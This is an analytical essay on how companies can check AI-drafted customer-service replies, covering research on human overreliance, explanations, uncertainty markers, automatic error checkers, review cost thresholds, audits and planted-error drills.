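An agent who reads a finished reply before thinking about the question has no answer of her own to compare it with. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways to make people think first. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested a replacement, but it missed the right ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

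Some workers saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. In one version, they also saw the AI's confidence when that confidence was low. Others had to answer the question themselves before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. Psychologists call such requirements cognitive forcing functions.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with an extra step |
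|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The extra steps more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better on those questions. Accuracy across all questions hardly changed, so the extra steps probably also made people a little less likely to follow the AI when it was right. That trade-off may suit a company better than it suited the online workers, because an agent who rejects a good suggestion usually loses half a minute writing her own reply, while accepting a bad one may cost somebody $60.

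The three extra steps did about equally well, but their costs differ widely. Unless the agent can use the time in another chat, waiting 30 seconds costs 8.3 cents at a wage of $10 an hour, nearly twice what GPT-3 saved the retailer per message. Writing a full reply first removes the reason for having the software. Clicking a button takes about a second, so it is the obvious step to try first.

Agents may not like any of these checks. Buçinca and colleagues found that people rated the system as more complex when it had an extra step, and that those who trusted and liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. If a company chooses the screen its agents prefer, they could therefore accept more of the AI's errors.

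A company could also use the extra step only when agents are least likely to check. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tracked people's trust in an AI on a ten-point scale. Whenever it rose above eight, they had to wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's recommendation, which made their final decisions more accurate. Ten seconds of an agent's time costs 2.8 cents, so pausing on a tenth of messages would cost about 0.3 cents per message on average. Knowing when to pause is difficult, because agents can't rate their trust before every reply.

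Another option is to ask the agent for one fact instead of a whole answer. Before showing a suggestion about returning a coat, the screen could ask her to select the return period from the order. She would then notice if the suggestion gave a different one. A quiz experiment by Xu and colleagues offers some support for this idea. People who answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers showed no sign of the overreliance that appeared when they saw its top two answers. Nobody in these studies tried this approach with customer-service agents.

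### When an explanation helps

Software can explain a suggestion in the hope that the agent will notice a flaw in the reasoning. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that this works only if checking the explanation is much easier than doing the task.

Five experiments tested the argument with 731 people, who had to say which exit a maze led to. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

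On small and medium mazes, people followed wrong suggestions about as often with the highlighted route as without it. On the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, people who saw the route followed fewer wrong suggestions. Those mazes are hard to solve alone, so tracing the route saved a lot of effort. The benefit disappeared when the researchers replaced the highlighting with written directions ("left, up, right"), which people had to match to the maze step by step. People also followed fewer wrong suggestions when right answers paid more.

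By this reasoning, an explanation such as "our policy gives customers 60 days" doesn't help an agent much, because checking it takes as long as checking the suggestion. Showing the order's "final sale" line next to the suggested sentence about returns would help more, because the agent could see the conflict at a glance.

Links to sources can help people catch errors, but they can also mislead. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that links made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier evidence that explanations, by contrast, raised trust in both right and wrong answers. The dermatology physicians who thought a source supported the model's wrong answer usually gave up their own correct one.

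### Explanations that mislead

The format of an explanation can matter a great deal. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and one or two scans. Some worked without AI. The rest saw GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

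| Format of the advice | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working without AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was right or wrong. For the list, only the first diagnosis was counted when measuring accuracy. Of the three gains, only the one from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

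The list of five options did the most harm when the AI was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other options. A company that shows agents several suggested replies might see the same effect if all the replies are wrong.

The researchers attribute the success of step-by-step reasoning to radiologists spotting the AI's mistakes more easily, but their results only partly support this. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a diagnosis alone. The AI was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, which would have helped anyone who simply copied it. Step-by-step reasoning kept an advantage after statistical adjustment for the AI's correctness, but it had no significant effect in the cases where the AI was equally right or wrong in every format. The researchers reply that this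 comparison leaves out the cases where the AI's help made the most difference.

The radiologists rated the formats as about equally helpful, so asking them would not have revealed which one misled them.

### Marking the doubtful parts

Software can also show the model's confidence. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that this helped people follow the AI when it was right and ignore it when it was wrong. Asking people questions about the AI's reasoning had a similar effect.

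A single score for a whole reply doesn't show the agent which part to check, so some researchers mark individual words or claims instead. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared these approaches in a study of 192 people who did not work in medicine. Each person judged the answers to eight difficult medical questions, half of which the model had got wrong. One group saw only the answer, another saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a third saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and a fourth saw doubtful words shaded in red. Everyone could open links to sources or search the web.

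None of the markings made people more accurate. Shading individual words raised people's agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Scoring each step led people to check less. They opened a source link for 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. They apparently relied on the scores instead of checking.

The researchers deliberately used scores that were not very good because current models are often confident when wrong. Better scores might work better, but they would have to make up for the checking they discourage.

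*SpanUQ* (2026), which describes a method for marking uncertain phrases, warns that readers may assume somebody has checked the unmarked text. It also explains that many methods ask a model the same question several times and treat disagreement among the answers as a sign of uncertainty, so they miss a false claim that the model repeats every time. A suggestion based on an outdated help page would give 60 days on every attempt, and the agent would see no mark.

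LivePerson's software removes invented web addresses and phone numbers and highlights the gaps. An agent who fills in a gap might reasonably but wrongly take the highlighting as a sign that the refund period in the next sentence is correct.

### Withholding doubtful suggestions

If software can detect doubtful suggestions, it could withhold them and have agents write those replies unaided. Suppose that 8 of every 100 suggestions are wrong and agents catch half of those, which leaves 4 accepted errors. If the software withholds 20 suggestions, including 5 of the 8 wrong ones, agents see the other 3 and accept 1.5 of them on average. If they also get 1.5% of the 20 unaided replies wrong, that adds 0.3, for a total of 1.8 wrong replies instead of 4.

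The company also loses the time that the withheld suggestions would have saved. For the retailer, this lost time costs 1.07 cents per message, so withholding suggestions saves money if a wrong reply costs more than about 49 cents.

Agents may trust an AI's remaining suggestions more when it withholds some. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested this with 455 people who made eight financial decisions with help from an AI. For one group, the AI gave no advice on two of the middle four decisions, and the instructions said that it gave advice only when the advice was likely to help. Everyone got advice on the last two decisions.

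Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, acceptance of that advice was 53% with the selective AI and 38% with the AI that always gave advice. Among everyone else, it was 68% and 73%, a difference that could be chance. Part of the effect on confident people may have arisen because, on two decisions, the AI that always gave advice recommended switching to an option that was only as good as the best alternative, which could irritate someone who had already chosen well.

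The AI in this experiment was never wrong, so accepting more of its advice was an improvement. An experienced agent who became equally trusting would also accept more wrong suggestions. But in the example above, withholding suggestions would help even if agents stopped checking altogether, because customers would receive 3.3 wrong replies per 100 instead of 4. This depends on the software finding 5 of the 8 wrong suggestions. Withholding suggestions at random would remove good and bad ones in the same proportion.

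### Software that looks for errors

An automatic checker can be a simple program that compares a date in the suggestion with the one in the order. Catching errors that don't have a fixed format requires interpreting the text, so companies usually need a second language model.

Chen and colleagues built a check for Stanford's patient messages, starting with a list of possible errors. Physicians and researchers wrote down 37 kinds. A language model then read 1,000 drafts alongside the patients' messages and the replies clinicians actually sent, and proposed 13 more. After a physician reorganized the list, it had 59 kinds, including missing safety advice and the wrong patient's name.

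The checker works in two stages. It first checks whether a draft has any error, then picks the kinds of error from the list and gives reasons. In one version, it also receives up to five similar past messages with the replies clinicians sent. These come from the same physician, department and specialty where possible, to show how that clinic usually handles such a question.

A physician labeled the errors in 100 drafts, and the researchers compared the checker's findings with hers or his.

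| | Without past replies | With past replies |
|---|---|---|
| Share of labeled errors that the checker found | 29% | 58% |
| Share of the checker's flags that were right | 23% | 44% |
| Drafts on which it gave exactly the physician's labels | 33% | 50% |

Using past replies improved both error detection and the accuracy of the flags. This is encouraging for customer service, where companies have millions of old chats, but those chats also contain outdated rules. A checker trained on last year's replies might wrongly flag a suggestion that gives the new 30-day limit.

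The 44% is a strict measure. If the checker flagged a faulty draft but named the wrong kind of error, the researchers counted both a false flag and a missed error. When they compared only the five broad categories of error, 60% of the checker's flags were right.

The 58% may be too high for ordinary use. The physician's sample contained a deliberately large share of flagged drafts, so errors the checker missed in unflagged drafts count for less than they would in a clinic.

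The checker was worst at finding violations of a clinic's own procedures, some of which were unwritten. It also often flagged instructions as unclear when the physician thought they were fine. A retailer's checker would probably have similar trouble with an exception that agents know only from their team leader.

Chen and colleagues also ran the checker on drafts that clinicians had used or discarded. It found 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per discarded one, so clinicians seem to have avoided many of the bad drafts. Omissions, such as failing to tell a patient to seek urgent care, made up a slightly larger share of the errors in used drafts. This fits the earlier evidence that people overlook what is missing, but the checker found only 36 errors in the used drafts, so one percentage point represents less than one error.

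### False alarms

A checker's flags become less reliable as errors become rarer. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 suggestions are wrong, and the checker finds 58% of them, or about 12. If it also flags 5% of the 980 correct suggestions, it raises 49 false alarms, so only about one in five of its flags is right.

Reviewing the flags may still be worthwhile. If an agent spends 20 seconds on each of the 61 flags, the company pays $3.39 for her time. If she would have caught half of the 12 errors anyway, the flags stop her from accepting the other 6. They then pay for themselves if an accepted error costs the company more than about 60 cents, before counting the cost of running the checker.

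This assumes the agent keeps taking the flags seriously. Wolczynski and colleagues cite research on hospital software in which clinicians began to ignore alerts after receiving too many. An agent who has dismissed four false alarms may also dismiss the fifth, even though it is about a child car seat.

### Letting people skip part of the work

Software can identify the output that people don't need to read, instead of flagging errors. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) measured how much this saves on six kinds of financial paperwork, such as finding the fees in a fund's documents or checking names against a watch list. He tested four models, each in three versions. The first only did the task. The second also had to cite a passage for each item and state its confidence. The third did the same, then reread and corrected its work.

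For each version, Ahuja used half of the cases to find a confidence level above which reviewers could skip checking the output and still leave no more than 1% of all items wrong. He then applied that level to the other half.

| Version | Share that people must review | Set-ups that stayed within 1% | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
| With citations and confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
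| With a self-check as well | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

The plain version doesn't show which items are doubtful, so people have to review everything. Citations and stated confidence halve that work and add about two seconds. The self-check saves a little more work but takes almost twice as long and did not detectably improve accuracy.

By Ahuja's own count, the self-check broke the 1% limit in four set-ups and the version with citations broke it in three, although he writes that only the self-check did. A company that adopts either should expect it to break the limit sometimes.

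The limit also depends on reviewers catching every error in the items they read. In the version with citations, about 5% of the items were wrong. If errors in the items people skip make up 1% of all items, errors in the items they review make up the other 4%. Reviewers who catch half of those would miss 2%, leaving 3% of all items wrong, three times the limit.

The models' stated confidence was much less useful for some tasks, such as summarizing real company filings, where it distinguished right statements from wrong ones barely better than chance. A customer-service reply is probably harder than copying a fee and easier than summarizing a long filing, so a company would have to test the confidence scores on its own messages. The extra time may matter too. Replies are shorter than these documents, but a suggestion that took 22 seconds to appear would help little if the agent could write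 the reply in 30.

### A second person

At Citizens Advice, a network of British charities that gives free advice, a supervisor reviews every AI-drafted answer before the adviser sees it, according to SCVO's *Building Caddy an AI support tool for advisor teams* (2025). While helping a client, an adviser sends a question to the software, called Caddy, which drafts an answer from trusted sources such as the government's website. After the supervisor's review, the adviser decides what to tell the client, so two people have a chance to catch an error.

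According to Stanford Law School, six local offices tried Caddy for four to six weeks. Supervisors approved 80% of its answers, and response times fell from 10 minutes to 4. The school describes the 80% as the share of correct answers, but it includes any wrong answers that supervisors approved, so it can't show how many errors they missed. Some of the other 20% may have been correct but badly worded.

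Debt-advice pilots at the British charity Money Advice Trust give an idea of how long human review takes. Advisers used AI to draft letters confirming what they had told a client. The charity's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* reports that the pilots produced over 500 letters. More than 45% were ready to send without changes, and another 47% needed less than two or three minutes of editing. The reviewer was the adviser who had spoken to the client, so she already knew what the letter should say. A second person would first have to read the conversation.

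A two-minute check is reasonable for a letter about somebody's debts but far too long for most chat messages, since spending even 15 seconds on each would use up the retailer's saving from GPT-3. If a second person spent a minute checking only the riskiest 5% of messages, the check would cost an average of 0.83 cents per message. The retailer might choose messages about safety recalls and large refunds, where customers would probably be more willing to wait.

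### Two checks can miss the same error

Suppose that an agent misses 40% of wrong suggestions and a supervisor would also miss 40%. One might expect the two together to miss 16%, because 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. That is right only if the supervisor is as likely to catch an error the agent missed as any other error. In general,

share missed by both = share the agent misses × share of those that the supervisor also misses

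Some errors are harder for every agent to catch. Suppose half of the wrong suggestions misstate the return period, which most agents know, and half give a false shipping date, which agents can discover only by opening the order.

| | Wrong return period | False shipping date | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent misses | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Supervisor alone would miss | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Both miss | 1% | 49% | 25% |

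Together, the two people miss 25% of errors instead of 16%, even though they never influence each other. This is because the errors that reach the supervisor are mostly the false shipping dates, which she is also bad at finding.

A second check may add nothing if it relies on the same source as the first. If an agent and a supervisor look up the return period on the same outdated page, both will approve the outdated figure of 60 days. Ahuja had a similar problem while testing his models. One of his answer keys was wrong, so two models lost marks for correct answers, and a third looked perfect because it had made the same mistake as the key. All of his automated checks passed because they relied on that key. He found the error only because the result looked implausible.

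One check can also weaken another. If an automatic checker finds 58% of errors and agents catch half of the rest, 21% get through. If agents relax because the software has already checked the suggestion, and catch only a fifth of the rest, 34% get through. Agents alone would let 50% through, so the checker still helps, but much less than expected.

A second check is therefore most useful when it relies on different information from the first. If the agent reads the suggestion for sense and tone, software could compare its dates and amounts with the order. A supervisor is more likely to notice what the reply leaves out if they read the customer's question first. Two human checks can also work well together, as they did for the dictated medical notes.

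### When does a check pay?

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, gives a rule for deciding which output people should review. Let q be the probability that a reply is correct, L the loss if it is wrong, c the cost of a review, and r the probability that the reply is still wrong afterwards. Sending it without a review has an expected loss of (1 − q) × L. Reviewing it first costs c + r × L. The review is cheaper when

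q < 1 − r − c/L

Suppose a review costs 10 cents, which is 36 seconds at $10 an hour. If an error costs $20 and 1% of replies are still wrong after review, the threshold for sending a reply without review is 1 − 0.01 − 0.10/20, or 98.5%. The company should review a reply that is 97% likely to be correct and send one that is 99% likely to be correct without review.

For a second review, q is the probability that the reply is correct after the first review. If 5% of suggestions are wrong and the agent catches three quarters of the errors, 98.75% of replies are correct after her review. That is above the threshold, so a supervisor's review would cost more than it saves. If an error cost $100, the threshold would rise to 98.9%, and the supervisor's review would save slightly more than it costs.

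The rule treats r as fixed, which can be misleading. A reviewer who leaves 1% of replies wrong when 5% were wrong to begin with will probably leave fewer wrong when only 0.5% were. It may be more realistic to assume that she catches a fixed share of errors, k. The review then pays when

q < 1 − c/(k × L)

The table compares the two thresholds for a 10-cent review.

| Loss per error | 1% of replies still wrong after review | Reviewer catches half of errors |
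|---|---|---|
| $1 | 89% | 80% |
| $20 | 98.5% | 99% |
| $1,000 | 98.99% | 99.98% |

For cheap and moderately expensive errors, the two versions lead to similar decisions about which replies to review. For a $1,000 error, they differ on nearly every reply that is more than 99% likely to be correct. Under the first version's assumptions, reviewers would make such a reply worse, so it is never worth reviewing, however expensive the error. That could happen if reviewers often add mistakes. If they rarely do, the second version is the better guide, and the retailer should have somebody review almost every message about a safety recall.

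Lonkar notes that reviewers differ in skill, may add errors or miss the same ones, and can let work pile up waiting for them. The company also has to know q for each reply, and a model's stated confidence may be wrong. Suppose a model's stated confidence is 99% but it is right only 95% of the time. With a $20 loss and 1% of replies still wrong after review, a company following the rule would skip a review that would have saved it 70 cents.

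Cheaper reviews are worthwhile for more replies. If showing the order next to the suggestion cuts a review from 36 seconds to 4, the review costs about 1 cent. If an error costs $20 and the reviewer catches half of all errors, a review is then worthwhile when the suggestion is less than 99.9% likely to be correct, up from 99%.

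## What can monitoring find after a reply is sent?

Some errors will get past any practical check, and monitoring is the search for them after replies are sent. A company can use it to estimate how many accepted errors it sends, find faults that recur in many replies, put things right for affected customers, and decide when to withdraw the software. These jobs need different information. For instance, one complaint may expose an outdated help page, but it can't show how many wrong replies agents send.

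### Choosing which replies to audit

In a random audit, every reply has the same chance of selection, so the error rate among audited replies is a fair estimate of the overall rate. The auditor checks each reply against the customer's order and the policy that applied that day. In an interview with Medical Economics (2025), the researcher Topaz similarly suggests that clinics compare AI-drafted notes with what people said during the visit and ask patients whether the two match.

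Random audits are slow. If 1% of replies are wrong, the auditor reads, on average, 99 correct ones for every error. A targeted audit covers replies that are more likely to be wrong, such as those that mention money or that an automatic checker flagged. The auditor finds more errors per hour, but the error rate she measures applies only to the replies she targeted.

A company can combine the two. Suppose the retailer's agents send 5,000 risky replies and 95,000 others in a month, and an auditor reads 500 randomly chosen replies from each group.

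| | Risky replies | Other replies |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| Audited | 500 | 500 |
| Errors found | 40 | 5 |
| Error rate | 8% | 1% |
| Estimated errors in the whole group | 400 | 950 |

The auditor found errors in 4.5% of the replies she read, but half of those came from a group that makes up only 5% of messages. To correct for this, the company weights each group's error rate by its share of all messages:

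0.05 × 8% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.35%

A purely random audit of 1,000 replies would have found 13 or 14 errors instead of 45. Its estimate of the overall error rate would have been slightly more precise, with a margin of about 0.7 percentage points either way instead of 0.8. Finding three times as many errors to learn from seems to justify that small loss of precision.

About 70% of the estimated errors are in the group that looked safe. If the auditor had read only the replies that looked risky, no reweighting could have revealed them.

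### Errors that leave no trace

A simulation of SNAP, the American food-benefit program, shows how much a reviewer can miss by following flags alone. State auditors re-examine a random sample of cases to estimate the payment error rate, the share of benefit money overpaid or underpaid. From October 2027, states with a rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the benefits themselves. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) used the auditors' records to simulate extra checks that staff could make before payment. An audit of sent replies happens after the fact, but its reviewers also have to choose which cases to check.

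In the simulation, 27 jurisdictions started with error rates of 6% or above. Of these, 19 got below 6% when reviewers checked only the cases flagged by AI. That number rose to 26 when reviewers went on to check unflagged cases, starting with those a statistical model ranked as riskiest. Software that reads a case file can't flag income from a job the applicant never mentioned. In Massachusetts, reviewers ran out of useful flags while the error rate was still above the limit.

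Without the flags, the risk ranking brought 25 jurisdictions below 6%, but typically cost about seven times as much as using both.

Chohlas-Wood assumed these detection rates rather than measuring them. The AI flags 80% of the errors visible to it in a file, and 80% of its flags are right. Reviewers correct 80% of the flagged errors they examine, while an ordinary check of one part of a case succeeds half the time. If the software can detect fewer kinds of error, flags alone bring only 14 jurisdictions below 6%, while the combined approach still brings 25 below that level. Checking unflagged cases therefore matters more when the software is weaker than its buyer believes.

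### The auditor's standard

Two auditors can report very different error rates for the same replies. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had three commercial products draft medical notes from the same 142 consultations. An AI model listed possible errors in the 565 notes, and two models then tried to refute each one. At least one error survived this check in 31.3% of the notes.

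On a sample of the notes, the researchers then changed only the instruction to the reviewing model. The model upheld 9.3% of the possible errors under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. The share of notes found to contain an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the instruction. Two clinicians who checked samples agreed with nearly all the errors upheld under the strict instruction. But they also judged every rejected item in their samples to be a real error, so the strict count probably leaves out many errors.

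If a company loosens its auditors' guide, its error rate will jump even though customers receive the same replies. The company should keep the guide fixed while it compares months, or have the new auditors regrade some old replies.

### Planting errors on purpose

An audit of sent replies finds errors that agents missed but not the ones they caught, so it can't measure the share of errors they catch. A company can measure that by planting errors, for example by having the software change 30 days to 60 in a correct suggestion. If the agent fixes the figure or discards the suggestion, she has caught the error. If she presses send, the software has to hold the message, show her the mistake and let her send the right answer.

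Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, proposed drills that plant errors in AI output to see whether people catch them. They used AI-drafted emails to patients as a hypothetical example but did not test the idea. They suggest a warning for someone who first misses a planted error, and training for someone who keeps missing them. If the problem is widespread, the organization could redesign the work or, in extreme cases, remove the AI. They advise against drills in live work where nobody could reliably stop the harm in time.

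For years, airport X-ray machines have added pictures of guns and bombs to images of real luggage and recorded whether the screener notices. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of these planted threats. But when 51 screeners rated a sample of the images, they found 34% unrealistic. Some showed an object that seemed to pass through a shoe, and others showed a gun lying on top of a small purse, where a terrorist would not hide it. The researchers conclude that the 88% probably overstates how often screeners would detect real threats. Detection rates are more useful for comparing screeners, since those who find more planted threats also do better on a separate test.

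Organizations can run such tests without collecting all the results or checking them for trends, as happened in US airport screening. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 review by Congress's auditors, the GAO, found that nearly 14% of airports had submitted no results from false-threat tests in 2013. The screening agency had not analyzed national trends in the results it did have. It issued new reporting procedures in October 2016, after the GAO recommended complete reporting.

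The agency also ran covert tests in which people carried prohibited items through checkpoints. Screeners at 40 airports did worse when a contractor ran these tests than when local staff ran them, and officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. Customer-service agents who share a chat channel could warn one another of a test within minutes, so a team leader who tests her own team may get results that make it look better than it is.

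In one experiment, *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos and then reviewed AI-written assessments of them, some with planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They revised only 21% of their own ratings after seeing a faulty assessment and 17% after seeing a correct one. Since people who doubt an AI's text may not act on that doubt, a company should record what agents send instead of asking whether they noticed a problem.

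### Realistic errors, and what they cost

Planted errors are easy to make too obvious. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), researchers inserted 100 errors into scientific papers to test AI reviewers, but the first set was too basic to distinguish the models. To make harder ones, they had to delete text as well as add mistakes. A company could also delete text, such as the sentence about tags in a suggestion on returning a coat.

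*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a similar test that also included clean copies of each paper, which revealed false alarms. According to the paper, the planted errors may not match the natural mix. Suppose agents catch 80% of planted false facts and 30% of planted omissions. If the company plants equal numbers of each, agents catch 55% overall. If three quarters of its real errors are omissions and the rest are false facts, the expected catch rate is only 42.5%. The company can learn the real mix by auditing a random sample of the AI's original, unedited suggestions.

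The direct cost of planting errors is small. At one error per 500 suggestions, the retailer would plant about 200 a month. If each wastes 30 seconds of an agent's time, that comes to 100 minutes a month, or about $17 at $10 an hour. With 200 errors, the retailer could estimate the overall catch rate to within about seven percentage points, but it could not judge individual agents, because each of the 350 would see a planted error only about once every two months.

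A much higher rate of planted targets could slow everyone down. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) tested planted targets with volunteers who searched for shapes in noisy images, as a stand-in for mammograms. Under the usual procedure, two people searched each image, and 4% of images had a target. Under the alternative, one person searched each image, and planted targets raised the share to 44%. With planted targets, people found more real targets but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing improvement in their ability to tell images with a target from images without one. In the first experiment, they also took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that an image had no target, up from 13.5 under the usual procedure.

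Agents may resent the tests too. Hunter and colleagues warn that people who constantly expect a trick may become anxious, distrust good advice or switch to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. The researchers recommend explaining the purpose after each test. An agent who fears for her job may discard every suggestion she can't verify in a few seconds, and the company would then lose the time it hoped to save.

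### What an unedited reply shows

Companies already have some information that takes almost no effort to collect, such as how often agents edit suggestions. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that researchers commonly measure how much clinicians change AI-drafted messages. It also found that clinicians in real-world pilots used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used.

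An average can hide differences in how people use AI drafts. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), analysts at a security operations center kept a median of 96.7% of the AI's draft when closing a case. They sent 35 of the 108 reports word for word and wrote 10 from scratch, so most of the variation came from whether they used the draft at all. A manager could also misread this percentage, because a report written from scratch still scored about 50%.

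When agents send a high share of suggestions unedited, the suggestions may be good or the agents may not be checking them. In the invented example below, three teams each receive 1,000 suggestions and send 700 of them unedited.

| | Wrong suggestions | Wrong suggestions sent unedited | Error rate among unedited replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good suggestions, careful agents | 20 | 4 (20%) | 0.6% |
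| Good suggestions, inattentive agents | 20 | 14 (70%) | 2% |
| Poor suggestions, inattentive agents | 100 | 70 (70%) | 10% |

All three teams have the same edit rate. An audit of unedited replies would quickly expose the poor suggestions, but telling the first two teams apart would take a larger audit. The company also needs to know what agents did with the wrong suggestions. Inattentive agents send 70% of them unedited, the same share as for suggestions overall, while careful agents send 20%. Because real errors are rare, the company can measure this faster by planting wrong suggestions.

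More editing doesn't guarantee better replies. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), physicians often edited notes drafted by an AI that had interviewed patients, and many of the edits shortened the notes. An independent panel compared edited and unedited notes and found no statistically significant improvement in the quality of care. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), a study of AI-drafted hospital summaries, separates edits that most clinicians would make from those that reflect one clinician's preferences. A rise in the first kind would be a better warning of worsening suggestions than a rise in all edits.

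Time on screen is another weak signal of whether an agent checked a suggestion. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) measured the time between generating an AI cover letter and submitting a job application. Among workers with below-average writing skills, 68% averaged less than a minute, compared with 51% of the better writers. The weaker writers may have been careless, or they may have had less to add. When a reply gives a delivery date, two seconds is too short for the agent to have opened the order, but an agent who took a minute may have been busy in another chat. A company would learn more by recording whether the agent opened the order.

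### When users grade the drafts

Physicians at UC Davis Health, in California, tested a quick way to collect judgments about AI drafts. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot in which 31 physicians used software that drafts notes from recorded consultations. The software produced 7,545 notes, and the physicians graded 356 of them using a form that took a median of 38 seconds to complete.

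Of the graded drafts, 18% had an omission, 11.5% contained invented information, and 9.3% contained real remarks that the software had misattributed or wrongly included. Four drafts showed possible bias. For each type of error, physicians rated the harm it could cause if uncorrected, from 0 for negligible to 5 for serious and imminent.

| Severity | Errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | Irrelevant details, such as the ability to use a computer |
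| 2 | 34 | Anxiety medication recorded for the patient instead of the spouse |
| 3 | 36 | A false statement that the patient was on methadone |
| 4 | 16 | An instruction to take aspirin that was not part of the plan |
| 5 | 7 | A false instruction to continue the current dose of a diabetes drug |

The 23 errors rated 4 or 5 came from 19 drafts, or 5.3% of those graded. This rate was measured before physicians corrected the drafts, so it doesn't show how many errors remained in the signed notes. The count also appears to leave out errors rated 0. One published example of these is advice on substance abuse that the clinician never gave.

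The pilot's users were volunteers who graded their own drafts. The researchers asked each user for 20 assessments, but the median user completed 11. A physician who doesn't notice an omission while reviewing a draft won't report it, so the errors most likely to get through are also the most likely to be missing from the results. Fox and colleagues did find omissions at a similar rate, in 15.4% of notes, but with different products and a different standard.

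In a separate set of 960 notes from the pilot, physicians left 14.9% unedited. A commentary in Medical Economics (2026) cites this figure while warning that people are tempted to stop checking accurate tools. However, physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they graded, so even perfectly careful reviewers could have left far more than 14.9% unedited.

A survey can reach more users, but it relies on what they remember. *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2025 survey of 1,003 British general practitioners, of whom 141 used software that drafts consultation notes. Among these users, 32% said they found errors often or always, 57% said they corrected errors often or almost always, and 14% rated the errors significant to critical.

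Those figures are shares of doctors, so 14% does not mean that one note in seven contained a serious error. The doctors also could not report errors they had missed, and the sample was not representative. The answers are more useful for choosing what to audit, because users said errors were more common when several people were in the room (38%) or when the patient had a complex history (35%).

### Complaints and silence

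Voluntary reports are better for finding repeated faults than for counting errors. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied 50,123 visits at a large American hospital system where physicians could comment on AI-drafted notes. Only 0.93% of visits led to a written comment, and 415 of the 470 physicians never wrote one. Those physicians may have had no problems, or may have fixed errors without reporting them.

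The researchers used software to group similar comments. The largest group of safety-related comments, at 18.5%, described wrong drug names, doses or instructions. The next largest was about sleep medicine and seemed to come mostly from one specialist who commented often. A retailer could group its complaints and refund disputes the same way and might find that dozens mention return deadlines. It would then have to audit replies about those deadlines to learn whether agents often misstated them or a few customers had complained repeatedly.

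### After an error turns up

Suppose a complaint leads the retailer to the outdated help page from the earlier example, which caused agents to send 2,000 customers the wrong return deadline over two months. Correcting the page stops new errors from that source. To find the earlier errors, the retailer can search for sent messages that mention "60 days" or "two months", and for every suggestion based on that page. It can search by suggestion only if it kept a record of each suggestion, the sources behind it and the reply the agent sent.

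Finding the fault sooner lets more customers avoid the loss. Suppose each customer asked with 15 days left before the real deadline, and the wrong replies were spread evenly over the 60 days. If the company finds the fault on day 60, about 500 customers still have time to return their purchases, and the company has to decide whether to honor the wrong deadline for the other 1,500. If it finds the fault on day 10, only about 330 customers have received the wrong deadline, and all of them can still meet the real one.

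Writing to everyone also reaches customers who would never have complained, so the company may pay refunds it could have avoided by keeping quiet. A manager whose bonus depends on refund costs therefore shouldn't decide alone whether to write.

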